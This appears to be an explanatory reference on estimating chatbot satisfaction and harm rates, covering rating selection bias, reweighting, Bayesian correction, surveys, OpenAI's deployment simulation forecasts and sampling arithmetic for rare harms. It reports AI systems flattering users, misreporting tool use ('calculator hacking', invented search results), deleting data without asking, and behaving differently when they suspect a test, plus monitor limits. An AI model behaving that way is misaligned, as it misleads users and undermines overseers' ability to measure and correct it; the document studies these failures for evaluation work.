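Ratings in online marketplaces can be even more favorable. *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback* (Dellarocas and Wood, 2006; published in *Management Science* in 2008) examined 51,062 eBay auctions of rare coins from 2002. Buyers rated 68% of their purchases, and 99% of those ratings were positive, but Dellarocas and Wood estimated that only about 79% of buyers were satisfied.

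The method relies on buyers and sellers being able to rate each other. In a simplified version, both sides always agree on whether a deal went well. Suppose that out of 1,000 deals, buyers report 600 as good, and sellers also report 480 of those 600 as good. Sellers who are happy with a deal therefore post a rating about 80% of the time. If sellers report 640 good deals in total, there must have been about 640 ÷ 0.8 = 800 good deals. The other 200 went badly, even if almost nobody posted a complaint.

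This works only if one side's decision to post a rating doesn't affect the other's, but on eBay it clearly did. Traders returned favours, and some feared a complaint would earn them a bad rating. The full model therefore uses the order and timing of ratings to estimate how each side reacted to the other. It also allows the buyer and seller to have different experiences of the same deal, and separates mild from severe dissatisfaction.

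| Buyer's experience | Estimated share of buyers | Chance of posting a rating if the seller had not yet posted one |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 78.9% | 68% |
| Mildly dissatisfied | 20.4% | 3% |
| Very dissatisfied | 0.7% | 79% (95% interval 52–97%) |

As in the Swiss hospitals, people with middling experiences were the least likely to respond. The estimate for this group is also the least secure part of the result. Only 163 buyers posted a neutral rating, so the estimate of more than 10,000 mildly dissatisfied buyers is based mostly on missing ratings. Dellarocas and Wood assume that traders either rate honestly or say nothing. If some disappointed buyers gave a positive rating out of politeness, true satisfaction was lower than 79%. If both traders in some pairs stayed silent for reasons unrelated to the deal, the model may have counted some satisfied buyers as dissatisfied.

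Later eBay data support the general conclusion, though not the exact figure. Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014) describes research on 44 million US transactions in October 2011. Buyers left negative feedback on 0.39% of them, but 1% led to a formal dispute. Many problems serious enough to report to eBay evidently never appeared as negative ratings.

Dellarocas and Wood recommended that eBay publish the number of transactions without feedback, and the same advice applies to chatbots. A developer that reports "95% positive" should also report how many conversations nobody rated, because readers need that number to interpret the percentage.

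Biased ratings can still help buyers tell good sellers from bad ones. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) fitted a model to eBay's records and found that after 25 transactions, buyers could correctly identify a seller's type more than 95% of the time.

### Chat users may rate bad answers more often

Chat feedback may be biased in the opposite direction, because users can carry on after a good answer but have a reason to complain after a bad one. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) mentions a deployed system whose ratings were only 34% positive, although its estimated true quality was 83%. If users' differing willingness to rate explained the whole gap, dissatisfied users would have to be more than nine times as likely as satisfied users to leave a rating. But the 83% is itself a corrected estimate, and part of the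 gap arose because some types of conversation attracted far more ratings than others.

Users' messages give some indirect support. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the tone of developers' follow-up messages to the coding assistant. About 7% of all turns were negative and 1% were positive. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports a similar pattern in two public collections of chats, where users' later messages often contained negative feedback but seldom praise.

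This doesn't show that most users are unhappy. As Nam and colleagues point out, a developer often has to say what was wrong to get a better answer, but has no practical need to say thank you. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) compared comments with satisfaction scores in two product surveys and found that many people who gave high scores also left negative comments. They may have been reporting one fault, hoping someone would fix it.

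The estimate also depends on the definition of a negative message. The classifier in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT also classified users' next messages, but it found more than four times as many good interactions as bad ones. The two products have different users, but a gap this large suggests that the classifiers also used different criteria.

Chatbot ratings have no good outside benchmark comparable to the vaccination count. Dissatisfied users, such as programmers with a broken build, plausibly rate more often, but a developer shouldn't assume that this holds for every product. With a companion chatbot, the users who are fond of it may be more likely to rate, as grateful hospital patients are.

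### Bounds and reweighting

The safest calculation counts every missing rating first as negative and then as positive, which gives the lowest and highest possible satisfaction rates. If users rate 2% of conversations and 90% of those ratings are positive, the true rate is between 1.8% and 99.8%.

The gap between these bounds always equals the share of unrated conversations, which is 98% here. In the eBay data, where buyers rated 68% of purchases, the same calculation gives a range of 67% to 99%.

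A developer can get a narrower range by assuming a limit on how much raters and non-raters differ. Suppose satisfied users are at most three times as likely to rate as dissatisfied users, and vice versa. A 90% positive rate means odds of 9 to 1, so the true odds of satisfaction are between 3 to 1 and 27 to 1, and the true satisfaction rate is between 75% and 96%. This range is more informative than the single figure of 90%, and readers who think three is too low can redo the calculation with a larger number.

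The second correction, reweighting, deals with topics that attract unequal numbers of ratings. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations:

| Topic | Conversations | Share rated | Ratings | Positive ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8,000 | 1% | 80 | 72 (90%) |
| Personal advice | 2,000 | 5% | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 1.8% | 180 | 122 (68%) |

The raw satisfaction rate is 68%, but advice accounts for more than half of the ratings and only a fifth of the conversations. Weighting the 90% rate for other conversations and the 50% rate for advice by their shares of all conversations gives 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. This correction requires knowing the topic of every conversation, including the unrated ones, which an automated classifier can usually identify.

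The third correction, inverse-probability weighting, weights each rated conversation by the inverse of its chance of being rated. Coding conversations had a 1% chance, so each rated one counts as 100 conversations, while advice conversations had a 5% chance, so each rated one counts as 20. The weighted number of positive ratings is 72 × 100 + 50 × 20 = 8,200 out of 10,000, which is 82% again.

The two methods agree here because the weights depend only on topic. Inverse-probability weighting becomes more useful when the developer wants to adjust for several characteristics at once, such as topic, conversation length and how long the person has used the product. It is less reliable when some kinds of conversation are very unlikely to be rated. If users rate only one in 1,000 conversations of some kind, each rating counts 1,000 times, and a few unusual people can shift the overall estimate.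 The method also can't represent a group that never rates.

### When rating depends on satisfaction within a topic

Both 82% figures assume that satisfied and dissatisfied users who talk about the same topic are equally likely to rate. The evidence from hospitals and eBay suggests that this is often false.

Suppose that within each topic, dissatisfied users are three times as likely to rate as satisfied users. The odds of satisfaction are then 27 to 1 for coding and 3 to 1 for advice, so the true satisfaction rates are about 96% and 75%, and the overall rate is 92%. Reweighting raises the estimate from 68%, but not all the way to 92%.

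Now suppose satisfied users are three times as likely to rate as dissatisfied users. The true satisfaction rates are then 75% for coding, 25% for advice and 65% overall. The raw figure of 68% was close to the overall rate because its two errors nearly cancelled out. By reweighting, the developer corrected only one of them and moved the estimate to 82%, much further from the true rate.

The ratings can't reveal which of these situations is the real one, since both produce exactly the numbers in the table. For each topic, the developer observes two things, the share of conversations rated and the share of ratings that are positive. But three quantities are unknown: the true satisfaction rate, *q*, the chance that a satisfied user rates, *r*₊, and the chance that a dissatisfied user rates, *r*₋. The two equations that connect them are:

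**share of conversations with a positive rating = *q* × *r*₊**

**share of conversations with a negative rating = (1 − *q*) × *r*₋**

Two equations can't determine three unknowns, so reweighting assumes that *r*₊ and *r*₋ are equal. Finer topics or more characteristics may make this assumption more reasonable, but it can still be false however finely the developer divides the conversations, because frustrated users may be more likely to rate than satisfied users with the same problem.

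### A correction that uses knowledge of how people rate

Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at the technology company Cisco, tried to supply the missing information. They used a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown, called a prior, and narrows it using the data. Their most successful version had priors for how people rate:

- The chance that a satisfied user rates is probably between 4% and 11%, with 7% as the central value.
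- Dissatisfied users are probably between 1.4 and 4.6 times as likely to rate, with 2.5 as the central value.

The model estimated a satisfaction rate for each topic, pulling the estimates for topics with few ratings partway towards the others, and then weighted the topics by their share of the traffic. It had no informative prior for the satisfaction rate itself.

Morandi and Viswanathan needed conversations of known quality to test the model, so they took 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, each with four answers from language models. GPT-4 had scored every answer from 1 to 10. They counted scores of 7 or more as satisfactory, which gave a true satisfaction rate of 62.5%. They then hid the scores and simulated users who rated some of the answers. In their main test, dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to rate as satisfied users, depending on the topic.

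Only 26% of the raw ratings in that test were positive, 36 points below the true rate. Inverse-probability weighting by topic gave an estimate of 38%, and the model with prior knowledge gave 55%, with an interval from 38% to 72% that contained the true rate. Versions without that knowledge were wrong by 22 to 33 points. One overshot to 85%, so using a more complicated model did not guarantee a better estimate.

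They repeated the test with different limits on how much keener dissatisfied users could be to rate:

| Dissatisfied users' chance of rating, compared with satisfied users' | Error of raw ratings (points) | Error of inverse-probability weighting (points) | Error of model with prior knowledge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| Up to 3 times as high | 18 | 12 | 4 |
| Up to 10 times as high | 36 | 25 | 8 |
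| Up to 30 times as high | 43 | 31 | 13 |

The paper's abstract gives the error of the raw ratings as 25 to 43 points, but the detailed results start at 2.5. The abstract's range leaves out that first row, which shows the method's main risk. When satisfaction had no effect on who rated, inverse-probability weighting was almost exact, but the model with prior knowledge was the worst of the three because it corrected for a bias that wasn't there.

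The error could be larger if satisfied users were more likely to answer. In the survey at the start of this reference, true satisfaction was 70%, satisfied users were three times as likely to answer, and the raw result was 87.5%. Adjusting that result on the assumption that dissatisfied users were 2.5 times as likely to answer would raise it to about 95%. The full model is more flexible than this calculation, but a prior that is wrong about which group answers more will still move its estimate away from the truth.

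The simulation also favored the method. The basic chance of rating varied between topics from 2% to 12%, with an average of 7%, exactly the prior's central value. In the main test, the typical ratio between dissatisfied and satisfied users was about 3, close to the prior's 2.5. The simulated users rated 17% of answers, many times the rate among Google's developers. The software that sorted prompts into topics could not place about half of them, so the researchers left those out. A company that did this with real conversations would introduce another form of selection, because it would be estimating satisfaction only among the half that fit into topics.

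Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that developers set the priors from the product's own statistics. If users give a thumbs-up in 5% of conversations and a thumbs-down in 10%, the developer would set the ratio at about 2. This shortcut assumes that half of all conversations are satisfactory. They argue that the prior is wide enough to allow for the error if the true rate is anywhere from 30% to 70%, a range they consider wider than is reasonable for a commercial product. But the deployed system they mention had an estimated quality of 83%. Ignoring differences between topics, that estimate implies a ratio above 9, while the shortcut would have set it at about 2.

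They also recommend checking the result against a small set of conversations that people have judged by hand. This is good advice, but it weakens the case for the model. If the developer has people judge 400 randomly chosen conversations, the estimated share that are satisfactory has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, whereas the model's intervals were typically 40 points wide. The model may be most useful for tracking satisfaction between such checks, with priors that the developer has estimated from them.

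### Asking a random group of users

Reviewers can judge whether an answer was good, but only users know whether they were satisfied. The direct remedy is to survey a random sample of users and make a serious effort to reach those who don't reply.

Suppose a developer picks 1,000 of last week's users at random and asks them whether they are satisfied. Four hundred reply, and 85% of them are satisfied. The developer then picks 100 of the 600 who did not reply at random and tries harder to reach them, perhaps with a second message and a small payment. Eighty reply, and 60% of them are satisfied.

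The 80 follow-up replies represent all 600 silent users, so the estimate is 0.4 × 85% + 0.6 × 60% = 70%. Without the follow-up, the developer would have reported 85%. Counting the 20 people who still haven't answered the follow-up as all dissatisfied, then as all satisfied, gives a range of 63% to 75%, compared with 1.8% to 99.8% for the thumbs ratings. Sampling error adds a margin of about 7 points, mostly because only 80 people answered the follow-up, so money would be better spent on a larger follow-up group than on a larger first round.

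Following up thoroughly with 100 people is better than sending a weak reminder to all 600. Asking only one question should also help, as it would have in the Copilot pilot.

Some details of the design can bring the selection back:

- The developer has to draw the sample before knowing how the conversation went. A question that appears only after ten messages will miss everyone who gave up after two.
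- The question must be able to reach people who have closed the app, for instance by email.
- Someone who sees the question and dismisses it counts as a nonrespondent, and the developer should include them when reporting the response rate.

How the developer asks for ratings also matters. *Real-time Patient Experience Surveys Lead to Better Scores* (Willner, 2025) compared two surveys of emergency patients at a hospital in Pennsylvania. Student volunteers who approached patients in person got answers from 313 of 625 (50%), while the hospital's usual postal survey got answers from 3%. Satisfaction with the care team was also higher in person, at 83 out of 100 compared with 75 by post.

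The higher response rate doesn't make the 83 more accurate. Several patients told the volunteers they were declining because they were dissatisfied. Others may have been too polite to criticise the hospital in person. The volunteers also approached whoever was convenient, mostly on weekdays, and their 313 respondents were under 4% of all discharged patients. The comparison can't separate these causes, but it is a good reason to use a neutral channel for the follow-up, so a chatbot developer should probably not have the chatbot itself ask whether the user likes it.

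### Whether favourable ratings indicate safety

Ratings from every user would show how many were satisfied, but not whether the system had treated them well. Suppose all 1,000 users of a chatbot rate it honestly and 900 are satisfied. The chatbot encouraged 30 of the 1,000 in a dangerous plan, and 27 of those 30 are pleased with the encouragement. The 90% satisfaction rate has no selection bias, yet it is the same among those 30 users as among everyone else.

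OpenAI encountered this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, which means it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

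User ratings contributed in two ways. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the signals it used to train the model, so training rewarded the kind of answers raters liked. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It also tested the new model with a small number of users before the release, comparing ratings, preferences and patterns of use, and the results suggested that these users liked it.

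Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage, and it went ahead because its other evaluations looked good and the signals from users were positive. It later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

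Selection may have made things worse, since the thumbs data came only from users who chose to rate. OpenAI has not published the ratings, so the size of any such effect is unknown. But selection was probably not the main problem, because the sycophancy didn't show up in usage patterns either, and those don't depend on who rates. Even if OpenAI had asked every user in the trial whether they liked the answers, many would presumably have said yes, because people often enjoy agreement. OpenAI needed to measure sycophancy directly to find it.

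OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good, which addresses the cause directly. It also planned to let interested users try some models early and give feedback. That may catch some faults, but the testers will be volunteers and will still mostly report what they like.

Anthropic has since compared ratings with a measure of harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, that could leave people less in control of their own lives. They call this disempowerment potential and divide it into three types. The chatbot might confirm a false belief, make a moral judgement that the user should make, or take over a personal decision, for instance by scripting every message to a romantic partner. They used a language model to classify more than 500,000 conversations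 that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three types had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The same pattern held across different subjects, so it did not arise merely because people like talking about relationships more than about code.

They also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened:

| Sign in the conversation | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
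|---|---|
| The user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| The user had made a moral judgement that was not their own | Well below average |
| The user had acted against their own values | Well below average |

Ratings seem to fall when users notice that something has gone wrong. Someone who sends a message the chatbot wrote and immediately regrets it has a reason to press thumbs-down. Someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy against them may instead be grateful for the chatbot's help. The method partly produces this pattern, because the classifier often identified the second and third kinds of harm from users' expressions of regret. People who regretted their actions later, or never connected those actions with the chatbot, would not appear in those rows.

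The comparison includes only conversations that users chose to rate, which complicates the result. Suppose that 80% of users are satisfied in each type of conversation, disempowering and ordinary, and that satisfied users are twice as likely as dissatisfied users to rate disempowering conversations, which are often emotional, but half as likely to rate ordinary ones. The thumbs-up rate would then be 89% for disempowering conversations and 67% for ordinary ones, even though users were equally satisfied with both.

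The study therefore doesn't prove that users in general prefer disempowering conversations. Sharma and colleagues also note that they can't tell how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. But a developer that relies on thumbs ratings will see disempowering conversations score above average, whether the cause is selection or real preference, and so has enough evidence to rule out using a high rating as a sign of safety.

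Training on ratings doesn't always make a model more disempowering. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score possible answers during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. This preference model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Picking the answers it scored highest did not change the share of disempowering replies much. Other training goals can apparently offset some of the effect of optimising for user approval, but they did not reverse it on these prompts.

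Trends in feedback are also hard to interpret. The share of these rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose during the study period, especially from about June 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why, and one possibility is a change in who rates. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 50 are disempowering and 500 are complaints about basic errors. If a better model halves the number of complaints, users rate only 750 conversations, and the same 50 disempowering ones make up 6.7% of the total instead of 5%.

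The researchers used rated conversations for this history because Anthropic keeps them longer than ordinary ones. A developer could avoid this selection bias by classifying a random sample of all conversations each month, then deleting the text and keeping only the monthly totals.

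## Sampling conversations to estimate how often a deployed system does harm

A developer can't learn from ratings whether its chatbot harms people who are pleased with it, so someone has to examine the conversations. Even with automated graders, a developer that handles billions of messages a week can examine only a small sample, and the harm rate it reports depends heavily on how it chose that sample.

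### Hard prompts, flagged conversations and random samples

Developers commonly work with three sets of conversations, which answer different questions:

| Set | How the developer gets it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Curated hard prompts | Picks or writes prompts that are likely to make a model misbehave | Whether the system can fail |
| Flagged conversations | Collects those that users complained about or a classifier singled out | How the system fails |
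| Probability sample of production conversations | Draws at random from the conversations real users had with the deployed system | How often the system fails |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in April 2026, includes a result from each kind of set. The hard prompts came from real conversations that earlier models had handled badly. GPT-5.5 gave an unacceptable reply to the harassment prompts 17.8% of the time. To study factual errors, OpenAI used conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a mistake. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.4, but its replies contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per reply. OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies in a sample meant to represent ordinary traffic would break its harassment policy.

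The harassment rate on hard prompts, 17.8%, is more than 300 times the rate in ordinary traffic. Both rates can be correct, but a reader who took 17.8% as the chance of getting an abusive reply in ordinary use would greatly overstate the danger.

Hard prompts can also make a system look safer than it is. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's hard-prompt scores with what its models did after release. Four models in a row, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, passed every hard prompt about extremism, but all four produced some extremist content in real use. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies while the scores stayed perfect.

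Estimates of the harm rate based on flagged conversations can be too high or too low. Suppose 2,000 of a million conversations are harmful, and users flag 100 of these along with 400 harmless ones. The harm rate among flagged conversations is 20%. Dividing the 100 confirmed cases by all conversations gives 0.01%. The true rate is 0.2%, so the first estimate is 100 times too high and the second is 20 times too low.

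A test made from an old model's failures may also flatter its successor. If an old and a new model each fail on 100 of 10,000 prompts, and 40 of those prompts are the same, the two are equally safe. But on a test consisting of the old model's 100 failures, the new model passes 60. (The old model would probably pass some on a second attempt, since its replies vary, so the real advantage is smaller.)

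Developers still need to test models with hard prompts, because a random sample of conversations may not include a request for help with a biological weapon, and a developer should know how the model would respond to such a request before a user makes one.

### How Deployment Simulation works

Nobody can sample a new model's production conversations until after its release, when any harm has already happened. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation for estimating the rates beforehand. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

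1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and remove the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Another AI model, the grader, checks each reply against a fixed description of every known misbehaviour. The share of replies it marks is the forecast.
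5. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

Suppose a user asked the old model three questions about a medicine and then asked whether it was safe to double the dose. The new model receives the whole exchange, including the old model's earlier answers, and replies to the last question. The user never sees this reply. Because the researchers sample messages, the resulting rates are per reply, not per user.

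The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of prohibited content, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing web search results.

Using real openings also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. If a model recognises a test and behaves better than it would with users, the estimated harm rate will be too low. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were tests, it classified 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from each group of older tests as tests.

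### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000 replies, a forecast off by that factor would be 15 or about 7.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 with those of two simpler methods. The first assumed that each rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2. The second used failure rates on hard prompts to predict rates in real use. For each behaviour, the researchers fitted a line relating the two rates across three earlier models, both on logarithmic scales, and applied it to GPT-5.4's hard-prompt result. The table shows some of the forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

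| Behaviour | Rate under GPT-5.2 | Hard-prompt forecast | Simulation forecast | Actual rate under GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | None | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | None | 10.6 | 32.1 |
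| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | None | 1.7 | 35.2 |

GPT-5.4 passed every hard prompt about non-violent wrongdoing, so the hard-prompt forecast was about 16 times too low. The simulation came within 5% of the actual rate. The simulation was more accurate than the hard-prompt forecast on six of the nine behaviours that had one.

The simulation's advantage was clearest when a rate changed a lot. Across three releases, the rate of some type of prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the hard prompts did in seven. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremism, where the score was always perfect and so never showed a change.

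The simulation did less well against the assumption that nothing would change. It was more accurate on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score on the researchers' main statistical test was slightly worse. Many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so the old rate was a very good guess for those. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate on eight. That result is more useful to a developer, who mainly needs warning of large changes, but it covers too few behaviours to be strong evidence.

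The OpenAI researchers also revised their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release. They had registered a first set in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered a new set in April, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. They later found errors in the two simpler forecasts. With these corrected, the simulation beat the hard prompts in six of nine cases instead of eight.

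The simulation's worst prediction, off by a factor of 21, was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted that this would become rarer, but it more than tripled. Calculator hacking also provides some of the best evidence for the audit in step 3. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later ran the audit on a simulation of that model, the audit detected it. OpenAI knows of no other new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT conversations it studied, so this success involves only one fairly common behaviour.

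To find the cause of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and the users' messages were unchanged, so any difference from the real rate had to come mostly from the simulation, for example because its web tools worked differently. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. Without its effect, using the old model's conversations would have put estimates off by a factor of about 2.5 at most. Selection bias was therefore the smaller problem, at least between models as similar as these.

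### What the forecasts can't show

Williams and colleagues left out many of the same people as OpenAI's usage studies, including those who had opted out of data use. They also left out conversations with attached files. The conversations they checked after release came from the same kinds of users, so the median error of 1.5 times doesn't measure the forecasts' accuracy for other users. If people who opt out discuss more dangerous subjects, the forecast and the rate measured after release could both be too low and still agree.

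Grader error can stay hidden in the same way. Suppose 20 of every 100,000 replies are harmful. A grader catches 16 of them but also wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless replies, which adds about ten. The measured rate is then 26 per 100,000, 30% above the true rate. If the same grader checks both the simulated and the real replies, the forecast can match the measured outcome exactly even though both are 30% too high.

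In the GPT-5.5 simulation, OpenAI found an increase in fabricated facts but suspected that its privacy filter had caused some of it. The filter removes identifying details from conversations, which may lead the grader to mark true statements as invented. The published rates for prohibited content are also higher than what users see, because they cover the model alone, without the other safeguards that can block a harmful reply.

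Traffic also changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that the typical behaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting the models' standing instructions at the time. They think it may be better to sample only the most recent conversations. But recent conversations can't show what people will ask once a new model can do something the old one couldn't.

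The simulation also covers only one reply at a time, so it can't capture a user gradually developing a delusion over 50 messages with the new model. In early experiments, simulating several replies did not noticeably improve the forecasts, though it may for harms that build up slowly.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

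### WildChat as a public substitute

Researchers outside OpenAI can replay public conversations in place of its private ones. WildChat is a set of a million public conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Participants got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing that researchers could publish their chats without their names.

OpenAI's researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the results with the real rates. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. The older result is surprisingly good for chats that were two to three years old. The 1.5 given earlier is a median, which large misses affect less.

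Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, discuss what the volunteers' chats leave out:

- People who know that strangers may read their messages probably avoid sensitive subjects. Harmful replies to someone in a crisis could then look rarer than they are.
- The chats are short. About 67% of the sample had no more than two user messages, so there is little chance to see a model's behaviour worsen over a long exchange. In 3%, the user only said hello.
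- Hardly anyone used the chatbot as an agent that carries out long tasks with tools, since these models could do little of that at the time. Errors were much larger for the behaviours most closely connected with such work, such as promising to finish a job in the background.

Weighting could correct for the shortage of long chats, but not for agent tasks that are hardly there.

WildChat may be more useful for comparing models than for estimating rates, much as the Facebook vaccine survey was better at ranking states than at measuring national uptake. But when Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more in a given way, they were right only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

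Broad comparisons gave more consistent results. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs. One explanation is that everyday lapses predict serious ones. Sheahan and Carroll also consider a less encouraging one, that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect everyday lapses too. The agreement between the rankings doesn't show which explanation is right or how often any of the models does harm.

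### How many conversations a rare harm requires

Suppose a developer reviews 1,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no harmful ones. The true rate could still be well above zero. If a share *p* of all conversations is harmful, the chance of finding none in a random sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

**(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n***

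The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 clean conversations, the limit is 0.3%. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 conversations with no harmful ones. Sheahan and Carroll use the same arithmetic when they note that 100,000 WildChat conversations give a 95% chance of catching at least one case of something that happens in 0.003% of conversations.

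The rule works for messages as well. At ChatGPT's July 2025 volume of 18 billion messages a week, even a very low limit leaves room for a lot of harm:

| Randomly chosen messages, none harmful | Highest rate still plausible | Harmful messages a week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 180 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 18 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.8 million |
| 600,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 90,000 |

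The formula doesn't depend on population size, so a small company needs as many clean conversations as a large one to reach the same limit, unless the sample is a sizeable share of the small company's log.

The rule assumes a random sample of independent conversations and a reviewer who never misses a harmful one. If reviewers miss half of the harmful conversations, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. Passing 30,000 hand-picked prompts gives no limit on the rate of harm in real traffic. If 30,000 conversations come from 3,000 people with ten each, and people who have one harmful conversation tend to have ten, the sample gives only about as much information as 3,000 independent conversations.

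Williams and colleagues needed a stricter version to say that GPT-5.4 had introduced no new kind of misbehaviour. They assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for as many as ten new behaviours. This gave a limit of 20/*n*, or roughly 0.003% for their sample of about 700,000 conversations.

Measuring a rate of harm takes far more data than ruling out a given rate. The margin of error depends mainly on the number of harmful cases found, and estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 100. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the developer would have to review about a million conversations to find that many.

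A small number of flagged cases can be enough to compare two models. For a September 2026 report, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own employees' coding tasks through GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's, a reduction of 53%. If the two counts are treated as independent, the 95% range for the reduction is about 30% to 69%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Neither model received a flag at the highest level of severity, which by the 3/*n* rule is compatible with a rate of such flags of up to about one in 18,000 on tasks like these.

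Some of the reduction may also be misbehaviour that the monitor missed, because the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and the same report describes Astra's reasoning as shorter and less revealing than Sol's. Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of its attempts, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% for the models that did the original work. When OpenAI left out the tasks on which either model voiced such a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that good behaviour under observation explains the difference, although a model may not write down every suspicion.

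### Reviewing flagged and unflagged conversations separately

A developer can learn more from the same number of reviews by reviewing a larger share of the conversations where harm is likely, then correcting the estimate for that oversampling. Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations use this kind of stratified sampling to find rarer harms.

Suppose a developer has a million conversations, and a classifier flags 10,000 of them as possibly harmful. Reviewers read a random 500 of the flagged conversations and a random 2,000 of the rest.

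| Group | Conversations | Reviewed | Harmful among those reviewed | Estimated harmful in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 500 | 50 (10%) | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 990,000 | 2,000 | 1 (0.05%) | 495 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,500 | 51 (2%) | 1,495 (0.15%) |

Of the 2,500 reviewed conversations, 51 (2%) were harmful. This share overstates prevalence by a factor of more than 13, because flagged conversations make up a fifth of the reviews but only a hundredth of the traffic. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by counting each reviewed flagged conversation as 20 (10,000 ÷ 500) and each reviewed unflagged one as 495 (990,000 ÷ 2,000). The estimate is then 50 × 20 + 1 × 495 = 1,495 harmful conversations, or about 0.15% of the traffic.

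A third of that estimate comes from one conversation. If the reviewers had missed it, the estimate would have been 0.10%, and if they had found a second, 0.20%. One more or one fewer harmful case among the flagged conversations would have changed the total by only 20.

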